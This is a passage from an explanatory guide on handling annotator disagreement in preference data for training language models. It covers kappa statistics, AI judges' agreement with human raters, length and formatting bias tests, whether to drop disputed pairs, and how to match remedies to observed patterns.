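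On summaries, the judges' alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. This was 0.074 higher than with the randomly edited clauses, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The interval allows for a small gain or loss, and Han and Kim warn that their result does not prove there was no change. The other two benchmarks showed no effect on alpha by the study's own standard. Agreement with people fell on the medical responses, but the drop was not significant after the researchers adjusted for running nine tests.

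Editing random clauses led to slightly better agreement with people than editing disputed ones on all three benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim attribute this to the editor having no way to know which reading of a disputed clause the human annotators had used. It could make all the judges adopt the same reading, but that reading might be wrong. They recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

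The panel had little variety, since three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models. On the medical benchmark, the edited criteria covered only 15% of the items, so any effect there would have been hard to see. We can't tell from the study how human annotators would respond to the same edits. Still, project managers are also guessing if they rewrite a disputed rule without finding out which reading serves users.

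In a preliminary check, two judges agreed on a wrong answer. One medical criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask follow-up questions, but both judges passed a response that contained nothing but follow-up questions. One of them had correctly explained that the response should fail. People can easily misread negatively worded criteria too.

### When AI judges agree with each other but not with people

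Adding more AI judges doesn't help if they share a blind spot. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' choices with people's on 2,430 pairs of health answers in three Indian languages. The judges had a kappa of 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. Noisy human labels could explain part of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if their reliability were as low as about 0.04, according to the formula for normalised cross-kappa.

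A second dataset had three human raters per item, so it shows how well people agreed too. These figures are correlations between scores:

| Quality | Judges with judges | People with people | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. On task quality, which had verifiable requirements, it was 88%. Averaging several judges moved the result closer to the judges' shared view rather than to people's.

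*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* reports that its two AI judges agreed with each other but tended to overlook missing information and subtle factual errors that people penalised heavily. A team that replaces disagreeing annotators with a panel of AI judges may therefore get a higher kappa and worse labels.

### Testing for habits that people share

Shared habits can also raise agreement. Suppose annotators can't tell which of two responses is better, but 80% of them pick the longer one when in doubt. Kappa on such pairs would be zero if they guessed at random. With this habit it is (0.80 − 0.20)² = 0.36, even though the votes contain no information about quality beyond length. A shared preference for headings and lists, or for a confident tone, has the same effect.

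A team can begin by computing kappa on its existing votes, labeling each vote by whether the annotator chose the "longer" or "shorter" response. Suppose two annotators agree on 71% of pairs and each picks the longer response 70% of the time. With randomly assigned labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.42. With "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement rises to 58% and kappa falls to 0.31. A general preference for length could account for this difference.

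That doesn't prove the preference is a fault, because longer answers may contain more useful information. To test whether annotators favor length itself, the team can pad a good response with repetition that adds nothing and ask them to choose between the two versions. If they judge by usefulness, the padded version should win at most half the time. With 200 votes on different pairs, the 95% interval is about seven points either side, so a 60% win rate for the padded version would be a clear warning. To test the effect of formatting, the team can randomly split annotators into two groups, show one group the pairs with their original headings and lists and the other the same pairs as plain text, and see whether the winners change.

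If a test shows that annotators favor answers for their length or style, the team can pair responses of similar length, ask about style separately, or add examples in which the shorter answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests fact-checking and expert labels for answers that are fluent but wrong.

### Whether to drop disputed pairs

The case for dropping disputed pairs is that a single reward model can't fit contradictory labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial cues, such as text format. Dropping disputed pairs also removes many labels that are wrong by chance. In the earlier mixed set of clear, close and toss-up pairs, a majority of three votes picks the more popular response 83% of the time. Among unanimous pairs, that rises to 94%.

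Dropping non-unanimous pairs removes 43% of the data, including more than half of the fairly close pairs. It also distorts the close pairs that remain. When 75% of annotators prefer response A, three votes for A are 27 times as likely as three votes for B. The 25% who prefer B would therefore supply only 4% of the remaining labels, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn a score gap of 3.3 instead of 1.1. The flipped harm verdicts described earlier suggest that removing annotators can also distort the data.

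*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of handling disagreement. People in the United States and Germany rated the toxicity of single chatbot responses, with about three raters per response. The researchers trained seven language models on the labels produced by each method and measured how much the toxicity of the models' outputs changed.

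| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The result for unanimous responses is weak evidence for this, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so training on only the unanimous ones used far less data. Keeping every rating also gave about three times as many labels as keeping one. Averaging the ratings is a fairer test because it gives one label per response, and it still came close to the best result. However, an AI model measured the toxicity. The study also used ratings, and comparisons may behave differently.

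How to handle a disputed pair depends on why annotators disagree. If the prompt is broken or a response is incomplete, the team should repair or drop the pair, usually without needing to look at the votes. If annotators dispute a fact, an expert should check it and correct the label. If they disagree about taste, the best default is to keep the pair and train on the vote share, as described earlier. The team should also keep disputed pairs in the test set and report their results separately, because users will disagree about similar responses.

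Even if the team keeps the votes, the finished model may not reflect them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that standard RLHF compresses differing preferences into one reward. Unless the team trains separate reward models or otherwise adapts responses to the user, a minority's votes only narrow the majority's lead.

### What a majority vote hides

A vote for one response doesn't mean the other is unacceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each prompt. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can reasonably accept either year.

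On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses. A system that keeps only the winner would discard the other accepted responses and exaggerate the winner's lead. Majorities accepted the response in the first position on 79 prompts and the one in the third on 73, but the first won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14.

Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded responses often reflect coherent local or cultural viewpoints. Two or more responses had majority support on 79% of prompts, but this is weak evidence for their argument. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting them at random at that rate would have produced about the same result (80%). The participants' written reasons are better evidence. An ordinary reward model also loses less information than a system that picks one winner, because it can give two good responses similar scores.

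The study shows that comparisons don't capture whether each response is acceptable. A team can collect this information with little extra work by asking annotators about a sample of pairs. This matters because disagreement over which of two acceptable responses is better is much less important than disagreement over whether a response is harmful.

### Matching the action to the pattern

A team should test any change on a small batch and check both the annotators' kappa with each other and their cross-kappa with the reference group.

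| Observed pattern | Action |
|---|---|
| Annotators read a rule differently | Decide which reading the project needs, then add examples |
| They agree on the criteria but not on the winner | Set the weights as policy, or keep the split vote |
| They miss errors that experts catch | Send checkable pairs to experts or fact-checkers |
| They change their minds on repeated close pairs | Offer "tie" and "cannot say" |
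| One person fails planted pairs | Retrain, then remove that person if the failures continue |
| Padded or heavily formatted responses win | Match the length and format of responses, and ask about style separately |
| Kappa rises but normalised cross-kappa doesn't | Look for shared suggestions, filtering or a common habit |
| Groups have stable, opposing tastes | Keep the vote shares, and consider separate reward models |
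| The prompt or a response is defective | Repair the pair and relabel it, or drop it |
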